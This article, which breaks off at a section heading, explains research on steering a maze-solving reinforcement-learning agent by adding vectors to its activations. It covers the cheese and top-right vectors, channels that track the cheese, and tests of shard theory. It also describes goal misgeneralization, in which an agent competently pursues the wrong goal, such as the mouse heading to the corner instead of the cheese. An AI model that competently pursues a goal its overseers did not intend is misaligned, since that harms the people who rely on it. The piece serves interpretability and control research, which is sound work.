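# The top-right vector: steering a maze-solving agent by adding to its activations

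## The maze network and the cheese vector, early 2023

The top-right vector is a list of 32,768 numbers. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner computed it in March 2023 from two runs of a neural network trained to find cheese in mazes. When he added the vector to the network's internal activations on later runs, without retraining the network, the simulated mouse it controlled often went to the top-right corner of the maze.

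Turner's group, Team Shard, worked within MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. It took its name from shard theory, a set of claims about how trained agents develop goals. Other researchers had trained the maze network to demonstrate one way training can go wrong. Team Shard's first successful edit to the network was a "cheese vector" that made the mouse ignore cheese.

### Training, and a goal that came out wrong

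In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward for some outcomes. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters so that the actions that led to reward become more likely. The agent here is a policy network, a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each available action. Each run of the network, from observation to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

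This procedure doesn't determine which feature of the rewarded situations the agent learns to steer by. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained several agents that steered by the wrong one. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They say goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. They consider it potentially worse than ordinary failure, because a competent agent can use its skill to pursue the wrong goal, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

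Langosco and colleagues distinguish a misdirected agent from a broken one by comparing two probabilities for a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. The first, p_agt, is the trajectory's probability averaged over agents pursuing every possible reward function, each weighted by its prior plausibility. The second, p_dev, is its probability averaged over "devices", policies that turn observations into actions without pursuing anything. They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when reward in the new environment is low but p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. In a 20-by-20 grid world, they could compute both. The resulting probability of "agent" was 0.9999 for paths that headed to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that imitated a policy lost outside its memorised route. The computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so for the maze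 network the label is based on watching what the mouse does.

The maze task is based on an idea from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. In the original game, the cheese is placed at random. Langosco and colleagues confined it to the top-right corner during training, then let it appear anywhere. They trained fifteen networks, and the nth network was trained with cheese only in the top-right n by n squares. Each network trained on 100,000 generated mazes for 200 million time steps. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of +10 and ended the episode. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later rebuilt the task as "Cheese in the Corner", with mazes of one fixed size and a simpler layout.

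With n = 1, the cheese is always in the corner during training, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward. With n = 5, a mouse that reaches the 5-by-5 region still has to find the cheese inside it, so just going to the corner doesn't reliably earn full reward, even in training. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that location still influenced their agents until the region became quite large.

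Team Shard's formal paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, October 2023), mainly studied the n = 5 network. The group picked this network because it misgeneralizes, because it is big enough to be hard for people to understand, and because anyone can look at a maze and see what the mouse is doing.

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters over its input, so each number in its output depends only on a neighbourhood of the input. The network takes a 64-by-64 colour image of the entire maze, and its output covers five actions: up, right, down, left and nothing. The convolutional layers form three "IMPALA" blocks, named after an earlier design. Each block has a convolution, a pooling step that shrinks the grid, and two residual blocks, each of which runs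 two more convolutions and adds the result to its input. Team Shard made its edits about halfway through the network, just after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block. The activations there, meaning the numbers the layer computes during a forward pass, make up 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 numbers.

The network also has no memory. Its action probabilities depend on the current image and on nothing that happened earlier in the episode.

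### Where the mouse goes

Because the mouse has no memory, one picture can show its whole policy for a maze. In a March forum post whose title the October paper reused, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) put the mouse on every open square in turn, ran a forward pass for each, and drew an arrow there. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of going right minus that of going left, and its vertical part is the probability of going up minus that of going down. If the network gives 0.7 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.03 to up, 0.07 to down and 0.1 to doing nothing, the arrow is (0.6, −0.04), almost straight right. The arrows omit some information (a missing arrow could mean "stay put" or an even split between left and right), but they are good enough for reading the mouse's behaviour. To show an edit's effect, the team subtracted the old arrows from the new ones and drew the difference.

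A number called a seed determines each maze's layout and identifies it. The mazes range from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25, with walls padding out the smaller ones. None has loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares. The mouse always starts at the bottom left and has one direct route to the cheese and one to the top-right corner. The square where those routes split is the decision square. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the route to the corner.

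When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the corner instead. Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and dropped those with no decision square or with cheese already in the 5-by-5 region. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of the remaining 5,239. In seed 59,195, for example, it failed to do so, heading for the corner from a square only three tiles north of the cheese. Too little training does not explain these failures, because a fresh network that Ulisse Mini trained under the same conditions learned to reach the cheese in almost every training episode.

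Sometimes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the top-right corner. In seed 0 it settles in a dead end on the right-hand side, far below the top-right region. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. They later considered this a mistake, after finding the same behavior in several seeds. An outside study from July 2023, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, describes such stops as very rare.

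The same study traced part of the misgeneralization to individual channels near the network's output. In channel 121 of the last convolutional layer, a high total reliably indicated that the cheese was above the mouse, as long as the cheese was in its training region. When the cheese was elsewhere, a high total often indicated the direction of the top-right corner instead, and the mouse still went up about 95 per cent of the time. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40 to 52 per cent, so the channel was a partial cause of the failure.

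### Building the cheese vector

Turner's idea was cruder and came months earlier. It was to run a forward pass on each of two images of a maze, identical except that only one contains the cheese, and record the activations at the chosen layer. The mouse is at the starting square in both images. Subtracting the no-cheese activations from the cheese activations gives the cheese vector for that maze.

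In a toy network with only two activations, suppose the image with cheese gives (1, 3) and the image without gives (0, 2). The cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Now the mouse moves to some other square, where the activations with the cheese in view happen to be (0, 0). Subtracting the vector turns them into (−1, −1), and the rest of the forward pass carries on from those altered numbers. In the real network the vector has 32,768 entries, and the edit is

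new activations = original activations + α × cheese vector,

where α is the coefficient. Subtraction means α = −1. Mini and colleagues tried tuning the coefficient and found that it made no appreciable difference.

If C is the activations with cheese and N is the activations without it, the cheese vector is C − N. Subtracting it from C gives C − (C − N) = N, so the mouse behaves as if the cheese had gone. But this cancellation holds only on the starting square, where the team computed the vector. On every other square the image and the activations are different, yet the same fixed vector is subtracted. The network has many nonlinear steps and was never trained with a constant subtracted partway through, so there was no guarantee that the mouse would still navigate sensibly.

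### What subtraction does, and what addition does not

The network navigated well. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues measured the probability it gave to stepping toward the cheese at the decision square in the mazes from seeds 0 to 99. Subtracting each maze's own cheese vector cut the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability moved to the step toward the top-right corner, and the probabilities of other actions, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. Cheese-seeking rose noticeably only on seed 16, by 0.005.

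Any large enough disturbance might stop the mouse from seeking the cheese, so the team also tried adding random numbers of about the same size as the vector's entries. This broke the policy. The arrows became small and scattered, and the mouse no longer headed coherently anywhere. The effect of subtracting the cheese vector therefore depends on its particular values, not just their size.

Mini and colleagues found that adding the cheese vector at α = +1 had no effect on cheese-seeking across the 100 mazes. The group had first guessed that the vector represented something like an overall drive toward cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly.

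Peli Grietzer proposed that the vector instead affects the network's perception of cheese, and only at one location in the image. Subtracting the vector would make the network register no cheese there. Adding it would signal cheese where the network already registers it, which would explain why adding it has no effect. If this is right, a vector from one maze should also work in another maze with cheese in the same location, even if the walls are different.

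The cheese vector's effect depends on where the cheese is. The vector from seed 0 has no effect in seed 3, but it makes the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795, where the walls are different but the cheese is in the same position. A vector often still works when the cheese is shifted by up to about two tiles in each direction, but fails beyond that. This is hard to reconcile with a general drive to seek cheese, which should not depend on the cheese's position. However, the evidence for the two-tile limit is qualitative, based on arrow plots rather than measurements over a large sample.

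A stricter check compares the edited network with an unedited one in the same maze without cheese. If subtracting the vector only makes the network act as if the cheese were absent, the two sets of arrows should match. They match almost perfectly in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does but "not the whole story".

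The approximation is probably so often good because convolutions pass information only between neighbours. By the edited layer, a piece of cheese in the middle of the image can have changed at most 100 of the 256 positions in each channel, and one in a corner at most 25. If the mouse's starting square and present square are both too far away to influence that patch, the activations inside it are the same as when the team computed the vector, and the subtraction removes the cheese's contribution exactly. Errors arise when the mouse is close. Seed 7 is a maze of only 5 by 5 squares, where the mouse is never far from the cheese, so a mismatch there is roughly what one would expect, though a single maze is weak evidence.

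One reader of the March post extended the perceptual account, arguing that subtracting a cheese vector from the raw pixels would delete the cheese from the picture. Any layer that is still mostly decoding the image should respond in much the same way, so the layer where the subtraction stops working would mark where the network starts planning its moves. Turner had tried the subtraction at every available layer, but only to pick one, and kept the layer that "seemed interesting". Turner chose it by eye, which is a reason for caution about the clean results from that layer.

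### The other fourteen networks

These findings could have been a quirk of one network, so in the follow-up post *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner tested the other 14 in the set, having deliberately avoided looking at their results beforehand. The recorded prediction was an 80 per cent chance that the technique would "visibly, obviously work" on at least 7 of them. Working meant roughly that, in mazes where the mouse normally goes to the cheese, subtracting the vector would leave substantially fewer arrows pointing at the cheese.

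That turned out to be too cautious. The technique worked on essentially all of them, though the n = 1 success is vacuous because that mouse never goes out of its way for cheese, so there is no cheese-seeking to remove. The n = 2 result is ambiguous because that mouse only rarely moves toward cheese. Turner illustrated it with seed 16 because the mouse does not go to the cheese in seed 0. The n = 14 result was messier than most, possibly because the coefficient was too large. These judgements are based on arrow plots, without the 100-maze measurement that supports the n = 5 result, but the effect is large and easy to see.

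The n = 6 network's cheese vector behaves almost exactly like the n = 5 network's when subtracted, but adding it on seed 0 does increase cheese-seeking. Grietzer's explanation for the failure of addition, that the network already registers the cheese as fully as it can, evidently does not hold for every network in the family. Turner did not explain why two such similar agents differ in this way.

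## The top-right vector: construction, results and explanations

Team Shard hoped that the cheese vector was an example of something more general. The group's algebraic value-editing conjecture is that simple steering vectors, activation differences used as the cheese vector was, can deeply change alignment-relevant properties of a model, such as how nice or deceptive it is, without retraining. When Turner was optimistic that this would work in language models, a teammate objected that if the conjecture were true, the team should have found more than one vector in the maze network.

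Turner agreed, and decided he would be much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another vector within a day. He had looked for others in January and found none, and his colleague Lisa Thiergart had already searched for a top-right vector without success. But by now he understood the network better. He thought for five minutes and tried his first idea, which he had given a 30 per cent chance of working, and it succeeded.

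The idea came from Peli Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the top-right-most square it can reach is closer to the corner of the grid. Two mazes that differ only in how close that square is to the corner should therefore produce activations that differ in whatever draws the mouse to the top right.

### Building the vector

To build the vector, Turner took a maze and opened a corridor in it, so that the mouse could reach a higher top-right square. He left the cheese where it was and put the mouse on the starting square in both versions. He then ran a forward pass on each and subtracted one set of activations from the other, at the same layer as for the cheese vector. If m is the original maze, m′ is the edited maze, and A stands for the activations with the mouse at the start, then

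top-right vector = A(m′) − A(m),

and Turner added it to later forward passes in the original maze with a coefficient α, as with the cheese vector.

The formula here follows Turner's post, which matches the appendix of the paper by Mini and colleagues. The body of that paper reverses the subtraction and leaves the cheese out of one term.

In Turner's experience, an open square in the corner is not enough unless the mouse can reach it through a corridor. So the useful part of the vector does not just reflect differently coloured pixels in the corner of the image.

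On the starting square, adding the vector with α = 1 gives A(m) + A(m′) − A(m) = A(m′), so the network computes what it would if the corridor were open. As with the cheese vector, the match is exact only on that square.

### What it does in single mazes

In seed 0, adding the vector at coefficient 1 sends the mouse to the top-right corner instead of its usual dead end. Most of the changed arrows are in the upper right quadrant of the maze. In seed 2, the mouse becomes much more likely to go to the corner. In seed 22, where the mouse had also been heading for a dead end, the new arrows mostly point up and right.

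The vector has no effect in seed 1. That maze is only 3 by 3 squares, so the mouse has very few choices for any edit to change. Turner found that smaller mazes are usually, though not always, less affected, and did not know why.

Turner also varied the coefficient on seed 0:

| Coefficient | Effect on the mouse in seed 0 |
|---|---|
| −1 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | Minor |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the top-right corner |
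| 5 | In the right-most column, goes up to the corner instead of down |
| 10 | Mostly unaffected, but more likely to go up in the right-most column |
| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left everywhere |

Turner's summary is that adding half the vector slightly increases the attraction to the top right, and adding one or two times the vector increases it more. The seed 0 results support this for coefficients between 0.5 and 1. Above that, larger coefficients don't increase the attraction further, and by 20 the policy has broken down. Mini and colleagues later tried optimising the coefficient for this vector too, and found no appreciable gain over adding it once. Turner could not explain why the mouse still behaves more or less reasonably with ten times the vector added.

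Subtracting the vector did almost nothing in seed 2 either, though one might have expected it to drive the mouse away from the corner. By contrast, subtracting the cheese vector works, but adding it does not, except in the n = 6 network.

### Moving the vector to another maze

A vector computed in seed 0 works in seed 2, where the mouse ignores the cheese and takes a clear path to the top-right corner. In seed 28 the same vector has a cruder effect, which Turner describes as "go up and then right", and the mouse doesn't quite reach the corner.

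The strangest transfer is from seed 1 to seed 60, a larger maze. The vector from seed 1 has no effect in its own maze, but in seed 60 it draws the mouse to the centre. The mouse finds its way there competently, so the edit has sent it to the wrong place without breaking its ability to navigate.

Turner does not explain this, but the padding around small mazes may. If the 3-by-3 maze sits in the middle of its padding, its top-right corner is near the centre of the image, and at least some of the vector's changes are there too. The cheese vector works only on cheese near its original position. If the top-right vector is also tied to a position, it would pull the mouse toward the middle of a bigger maze, as this one did. This is a guess from a single pair of mazes, and testing it would require vectors from small mazes of several sizes.

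Turner also added the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector, and the mouse both ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues had expected that the two edits might interfere destructively, and were surprised when they did not. In their appendix, they say only that the vectors "sometimes" avoid interfering. This was also an easier test than combining vectors that pull the mouse toward different places, because subtracting the cheese vector already tends to send the mouse toward the corner.

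### The test on 100 mazes

All the evidence so far comes from arrow plots of mazes that Turner or his colleagues chose to show. For the October paper, Mini and colleagues also measured the vector's effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes. For each maze, they recorded the probability of the first step toward the top-right corner with the vector added, with it subtracted, and with no edit. Adding the vector raised this probability, an effect they call strong, but subtracting the vector did not lower it.

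This is good evidence that the vector changes the mouse's choice in many mazes, and that the asymmetry between adding and subtracting is not limited to seeds 0 and 2. But the measurement covers one step on one square, so it doesn't show how often the mouse reaches the corner. The results on coefficients, transfer and combination are still based on the selected mazes.

A rise in this probability also isn't clear evidence of attraction to the corner. At a decision square, the main alternative to the corner is the cheese, so an edit that only weakened the pull of the cheese would raise the probability of the corner step too. Subtracting the cheese vector does this. Seed 0 is better evidence of a real pull toward the corner, because the mouse had been settling in a dead end there, not at the cheese, and making it ignore cheese would not obviously get it out.

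Decision squares are a poor place to look for a fall in corner-seeking when the vector is subtracted. In the March measurements, the median probability of the step toward the cheese was 0.81, so in half of those mazes the corner step started with a probability of at most 0.19, and subtraction could not lower it by much. This can't fully explain why subtraction had so little effect, because the arrows in seeds 0 and 2 barely move under subtraction anywhere in the maze.

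Neither Turner's post nor the October paper reports a random-vector control for the top-right vector. The March test with random numbers was for the cheese vector, and Turner's replication on the other 14 networks covered only that vector. In the paper's random comparison, the team replaced the activations of eleven channels that track the cheese with activations from other mazes, and did the same for eleven randomly chosen channels. The July study, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, used Team Shard's tools on the same network but did not retest either vector.

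The missing control probably matters little for seed 0. Random numbers broke the policy in the cheese-vector test, and noise seems unlikely to steer the mouse out of a dead end and up to one particular corner. The control matters more for the 100 mazes, because this mouse already tends to go up and right when the cheese isn't attracting it. A random vector of matching size, confined to the same part of the image, would show how much of the measured rise comes from disturbance alone. The lack of replication is a bigger gap, since nobody has reported whether a top-right vector works in any of the other networks.

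### More desire for the corner, or a false corridor

Turner thinks it is reasonable to say that the vector makes the network "want" the corner more, in certain mazes. In his analogy, we record someone's neural activity while they watch television at home, once while they smell a donut and once without the donut, and subtract the second recording from the first. If we add the difference to their neural activity at work, they want to eat more donuts. By "wants X" Turner means that something "contextually influences the policy to steer towards X", and he says he could imagine changing his mind about whether this describes the vector well. Mini and colleagues give a slightly more mechanical account, hypothesising that the policy tracks the "priority" of going to the top-right corner and that adding the vector raises this priority.

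Turner's definition is about behaviour, so it doesn't determine what has changed inside the network. A mouse may steer to the corner because it has a stronger taste for corners, or because it now perceives an open corridor where there is a wall, even though its tastes are unchanged. In both cases, it wants the corner more in Turner's sense. The two situations in the donut analogy also differ only in a smell.

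One commenter on Turner's post argued that the vector represents an open corridor. In an admittedly simplified model, the mouse values a square at x + y, its distance rightward plus its distance upward, with 10 extra points for finding the cheese. The mouse then compares the value of the cheese with the highest x + y it can reach. With invented numbers, if the cheese is at x + y = 24, it is worth 34, and the mouse chooses it over a best reachable square worth 32. If a corridor opens to a square worth 36, the mouse goes to the top right instead, even though only the apparent layout of the maze has changed and its values have not. The commenter thought this was the most obvious interpretation because an open corridor is the only difference between the two mazes used to build the vector.

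The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to control a more capable system this way. In a related dispute about a channel that tracks the cheese, the Alignment Forum user CatGoddess accepted that changing an agent's belief about where the cheese is can redirect it, but did not expect such edits to scale. CatGoddess argued that in a smart enough agent making complicated plans, changing a belief would not reliably produce a particular kind of behaviour.

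The evidence favours the corridor account of the top-right vector. This account follows directly from how Turner built the vector, and it is exactly true on the starting square, where the edited activations are those of a maze with the corridor open. It would also explain why the mouse went to the centre of seed 60. The obvious check is to compare the arrows under the vector with those of an unedited network in the maze where the corridor really is open. The team made the equivalent comparison for the cheese vector, but neither the post nor the paper reports it for the top-right vector.

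### Why subtracting might do nothing

The corridor account may also explain the asymmetry. A commenter on Turner's post wrote that adding the vector creates the illusion of a path. Subtracting it would remove the representation of such a path, but the maze had no such path to begin with, so subtraction does nothing.

Subtracting a vector always changes the activations, so this explanation also requires something later in the network to discard the change. Another commenter pointed to ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so lowering a number that is already negative doesn't change the output.

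A small example shows how this could work. The numbers are made up for illustration and do not come from the maze network. Let s be the evidence for an open corridor to the corner, and let a later unit output max(0, s − 1), so that it stays silent until s passes 1. In the original maze s is 0.8 and the output is 0. Suppose that adding the top-right vector once raises s by 2. Then:

- with the vector added, s = 2.8 and the output is 1.8;
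- with half the vector added, s = 1.8 and the output is 0.8;
- with the vector subtracted, s = −1.2 and the output is 0, the same as with no edit.

Adding the vector works, and adding more of it works better, but subtracting it does nothing. The same commenter speculated that a very large addition pushes the network beyond the range where it behaves roughly linearly, which would fit the collapse at coefficient 20.

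The commenter abhatt349 was not persuaded by this argument. If the network registers a path, it presumably uses that information to compute a "top-right affinity" that influences where the mouse goes. In the example, let this affinity be 3 plus the unit's output, because the mouse is often drawn to the corner even without the corridor. If the vector changes s, subtracting it leaves the affinity at 3. But if the vector adds 2 to the affinity directly, subtracting it lowers the affinity from 3 to 1, and the mouse should become less drawn to the corner. The disagreement is therefore about whether the edited activations are closer to a representation of a path or to an affinity computed from it. Subtraction did not have this effect, which favours the path, provided that the affinity was not already at its own minimum.

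abhatt349 also asked what "representation of a path" was supposed to mean. It could mean that one can reconstruct the whole route to the corner from the activations. It could also mean something much weaker, such as an activation that reliably correlates with whether a route exists or how long it is. The corridor account needs only the weaker version.

Turner was puzzled that the vector transfers between mazes. If it encoded a goal of going to the top right, he would have expected that goal to be entangled with information about where the walls are. Transfer would make more sense, abhatt349 argued, if the vector controls which circuits the network uses, or how much weight each of several heuristics gets.

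The July study gives this some indirect support, because it found parts of the network that push for particular directions. The last convolutional layer has an "up" channel, 121, and a nearly symmetrical "right" channel, 73. When channel 73's total was high at a decision square and the cheese was outside its training region, the mouse went right in 98 per cent of cases, although right led to the cheese in only 33 per cent. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* proposes that the final layers add up many such pushes, and that the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner depending on which total is larger. A vector that strengthened the pushes toward the corner would raise the corner's total relative to the cheese's. A false corridor could have the same effect further down the network, so this view and the corridor account may describe two stages of the same process.

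### Tests that commenters proposed

abhatt349 proposed several ways of finding out more. The main one was to take the few layers just after the edit, call their combined function f, and plot

diff(t) = f(activations + t × top-right vector) − f(activations)

for small values of t, in various mazes. The failure of subtraction and the uneven effect of larger coefficients are both signs that the network responds nonlinearly to t, so one plot might explain both. In the ReLU example the plot would be flat up to t = 0.1 and then rise in a straight line. If the relevant nonlinearity comes much later in the network, though, these layers would not show it.

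The same method extends to the combination of vectors. With s now standing for the coefficient of the cheese vector, the claim that the effects add up is

diff(s, t) = diff(s, 0) + diff(0, t).

Turner's results suggest that this roughly holds when s is negative, t is positive and neither is too large. abhatt349 was surprised that the boundaries should fall right at zero.

Another proposal was to edit a later layer, which is more likely to hold an affinity than a path, so subtraction might begin to work there. This may not be practical, since one commenter recalled that the current layer was the only one to give good results for the cheese vector, though they had not checked recently. A simpler experiment would look for activations that correlate with the distance to the top-right-most reachable square, or with that square's distance from the corner. That could show which layers and channels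 carry the information, and so where an edit is most likely to work. To test whether this kind of architecture can support competing circuits at all, abhatt349 suggested writing the parameters of a toy network by hand, with two subcircuits and a third that sets their relative weights. The October paper reports none of these experiments.

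## What the maze agent showed about shard theory

Team Shard had set out to find competing circuits whose influence changes from one situation to another. The idea comes from shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope first proposed as an account of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, defines shards as influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. Suppose a friend's smile activates someone's reward centre. The brain then strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a pull toward friendship that affects some decisions strongly and others hardly at all.

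In a 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan described shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. According to the forum reference entry *Shard Theory* (last edited January 2026), training an artificial network reinforces the circuits behind any shard that earns reward, which makes the shard more likely to activate on similar inputs. The rival view is that an agent has one fixed objective, or utility function, and pursues it in every situation.

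One reader of the March post could see no connection to shard theory beyond the team's name. Turner replied with a list of claims, three of which the maze network can test:

- An agent has several goals, and different goals are active in different contexts.
- Past reinforcement predicts which goals will be active. It matters, for example, whether the cheese is near the top-right corner, as it was in training.
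- Each goal consists of smaller circuits, or "subshards", that researchers can edit separately.

Turner's verdict was that the team had looked for shards and, he thought, found them.

He wrote that list after seeing the results, but before the team published them he had asked readers to assign probabilities to possible findings, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted under the name TurnTrout. One question offered three descriptions of the network: a single objective that it plans over, several contextually activated goals, or something weirder than either. One reader gave these 80, 15 and 5 per cent, another gave 10, 60 and 30, and a third put 99 per cent on "weirder".

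So the shard answer was far from obvious to this audience. However, the post records only what outsiders expected. The team had already finished its first round of experiments, and Turner promised the team's forecasts for a later retrospective. The post therefore doesn't show that shard theory's proponents predicted the result.

### What predicts the mouse's choice

Mini and colleagues tested the first two claims on the 5,239 mazes where the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner. They reasoned that if features of the maze predict the choice, the mouse's goal depends on context and isn't picked at random. They measured the distances between the cheese, the decision square and the top-right corner, both in steps along the corridors and in a straight line. They then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of such features into a probability that the mouse reaches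 the cheese. They fitted each regression on 80 per cent of the mazes and tested it on the rest.

Many of these distances are strongly correlated, which can make the weights in a regression misleading. Mini and colleagues therefore kept only the three whose weights never changed sign over 2,000 random splits of the data:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
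- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse is more likely to reach the cheese when any of these three distances is short. Together they predict whether it gets there with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it does, which reduces errors by a bit more than a third.

These effects fit the second claim. When the mouse moved unambiguously toward cheese in training, the cheese was almost always close to both the mouse and the corner. Under shard theory, we would expect more cheese-seeking in mazes that resemble those situations. But other views lead to much the same prediction. One forecaster expected the mouse to go to cheese within about five squares, reasoning that a convolutional network could easily learn a rule for nearby cheese that works anywhere in the image.

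The first claim needs more than predictability, because an agent with a single fixed objective would be predictable too.

### Steps and straight lines

In the simplest single-objective account, the mouse assigns a fixed value C to the cheese and a fixed value K to the corner, and discounts each by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it must take. If the cheese is d steps away and the corner is e steps away, the mouse goes to the cheese when

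C × γ^d > K × γ^e.

In this account, the only distance that matters is the number of steps to the cheese. Cheese just behind a wall may be thirty steps away, and the mouse would treat it like any other cheese at that distance. The account is wrong if the mouse is more drawn to cheese that looks closer when the number of steps is the same. Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse does behave this way, and that visual proximity activates its pursuit of cheese.

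The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Here is what happens to the accuracy when they drop each distance in turn:

| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without straight-line distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |

Dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points. That alone doesn't show the distance is unimportant, since dropping the number of steps lowers accuracy even less. The two are correlated at 0.886, so each can largely stand in for the other. But hand-edited mazes gave separate evidence that the step count matters. When the team lengthened the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became far less likely to go there. Edits that changed the straight-line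 distance were harder to make, and their results were mixed.

Two further checks weakened the case for straight-line distance to the cheese as a factor. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it from the regression did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues also fitted the regression to the networks trained with larger and smaller cheese regions, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficient for straight-line distance was zero for n = 3, 11 and 12, and positive for n = 14. The other two distances had negative coefficients in all thirteen networks. Grietzer and Turner themselves rated the evidence for straight-line distance as weak.

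The same data contain a better argument against the simple discounting agent. The distance from the cheese to the corner does not appear in the inequality, yet dropping it lowers prediction accuracy by 6.5 points. The number of steps from the decision square to the corner, e, should matter to a discounting agent just as d does, but e alone predicted the outcome slightly less accurately than always guessing "cheese".

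This rules out the simplest utility function, but not a more elaborate one that the team offered. Suppose the agent receives some value on every turn, more of it the closer it is to the top right, and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. It discounts time, and it doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. The agent then gives up little value by fetching cheese near the corner, because it stays near the corner throughout, but fetching distant cheese means spending many turns far from the corner. This single fixed objective would produce both of the well-supported effects. It wouldn't obviously produce the third, so the case for shards over this alternative depends heavily on the weakest of the three factors.

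Grietzer and Turner doubted that such a model would pass a numerical test but thought it should be tested fairly. The October paper doesn't report such a test. Grietzer and Turner also suspected that the mouse's priorities shift as it moves through a maze, which would be hard to reconcile with any fixed objective. Statistics on one choice per maze can't show whether the priorities shift. The top-right vector doesn't establish a separate corner goal either, since it may work by creating the appearance of a corridor.

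### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The third claim is about the network's internals. Grietzer was looking through the channels that the cheese vector alters when he noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The team inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven that track the cheese.

Mini and colleagues then changed just one of 32,768 activations, setting it to +5.5, a strength they had tuned on seed 0. The activation was in channel 55, at a position corresponding to some other part of the maze, and the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. Sometimes it ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores cheese, and it was hardest to steer to places far from the route to the top-right corner. Turner roughly estimated that in the largest mazes, editing about eleven activations succeeded 50 per cent of the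 time for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right.

To measure this control, the team removed the cheese and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the direct path to a target, which makes long and short paths comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At those rates, editing all eleven channels would roughly double the chance of making every move correctly on a ten-step path, from about 1.3 per cent to 2.6 per cent. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

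A second experiment tested what information the eleven channels carry. The team resampled the channels, replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, resampling from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, it changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else. The channels therefore contribute mostly, but not only, the cheese's location.

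A comparison with eleven randomly chosen channels, over 30 mazes, supports the same conclusion less strongly. Resampling the cheese-tracking channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26 per cent when the cheese location was random and 0.88 per cent when it was the same. Resampling the random channels changed them by 0.54 and 0.60 per cent respectively, so the cheese's location made little difference. Turner had expected a clearer difference between the two sets of channels if the team's hypothesis was true. But the averages cover every open square, including many where no edit would change much.

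### Belief or motivation

CatGoddess asked why the team described channel 55 as part of a cheese-seeking motivation when it could simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and channel 55 changes when the cheese moves.

Grietzer replied that the channels seem to start different computations, each encouraging the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. His best example is channel 42. Editing it affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, while editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55. This difference would be surprising if the channels were just copies of one belief.

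Turner replied that he uses "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for whatever part of the network's computation attracts the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese. By this definition, changing where the mouse registers the cheese counts as changing the motivation. He argued that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that do not look motivational, and that this will feel strange the first few times people see it. He agreed with CatGoddess that editing beliefs would not give scalable control over a smarter agent, and said he was more interested in how learned motivations are structured.

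The resampling results favour CatGoddess's description of channel 55. When the team copied in activations from a maze with cheese near the corner, the mouse went to that location. When the copied cheese was far from the corner, the mouse ignored it, as it often does with real cheese there. The edit changed where the cheese appeared to be, but not the rule for when to pursue it. The channels must do different jobs for the third claim to mean more than that the network stores the cheese's location in several places. Channel 42 suggests that they do, but the evidence is a handful of plots, and the team said it did not understand how to use that channel reliably.

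### Did the network learn to maximize reward?

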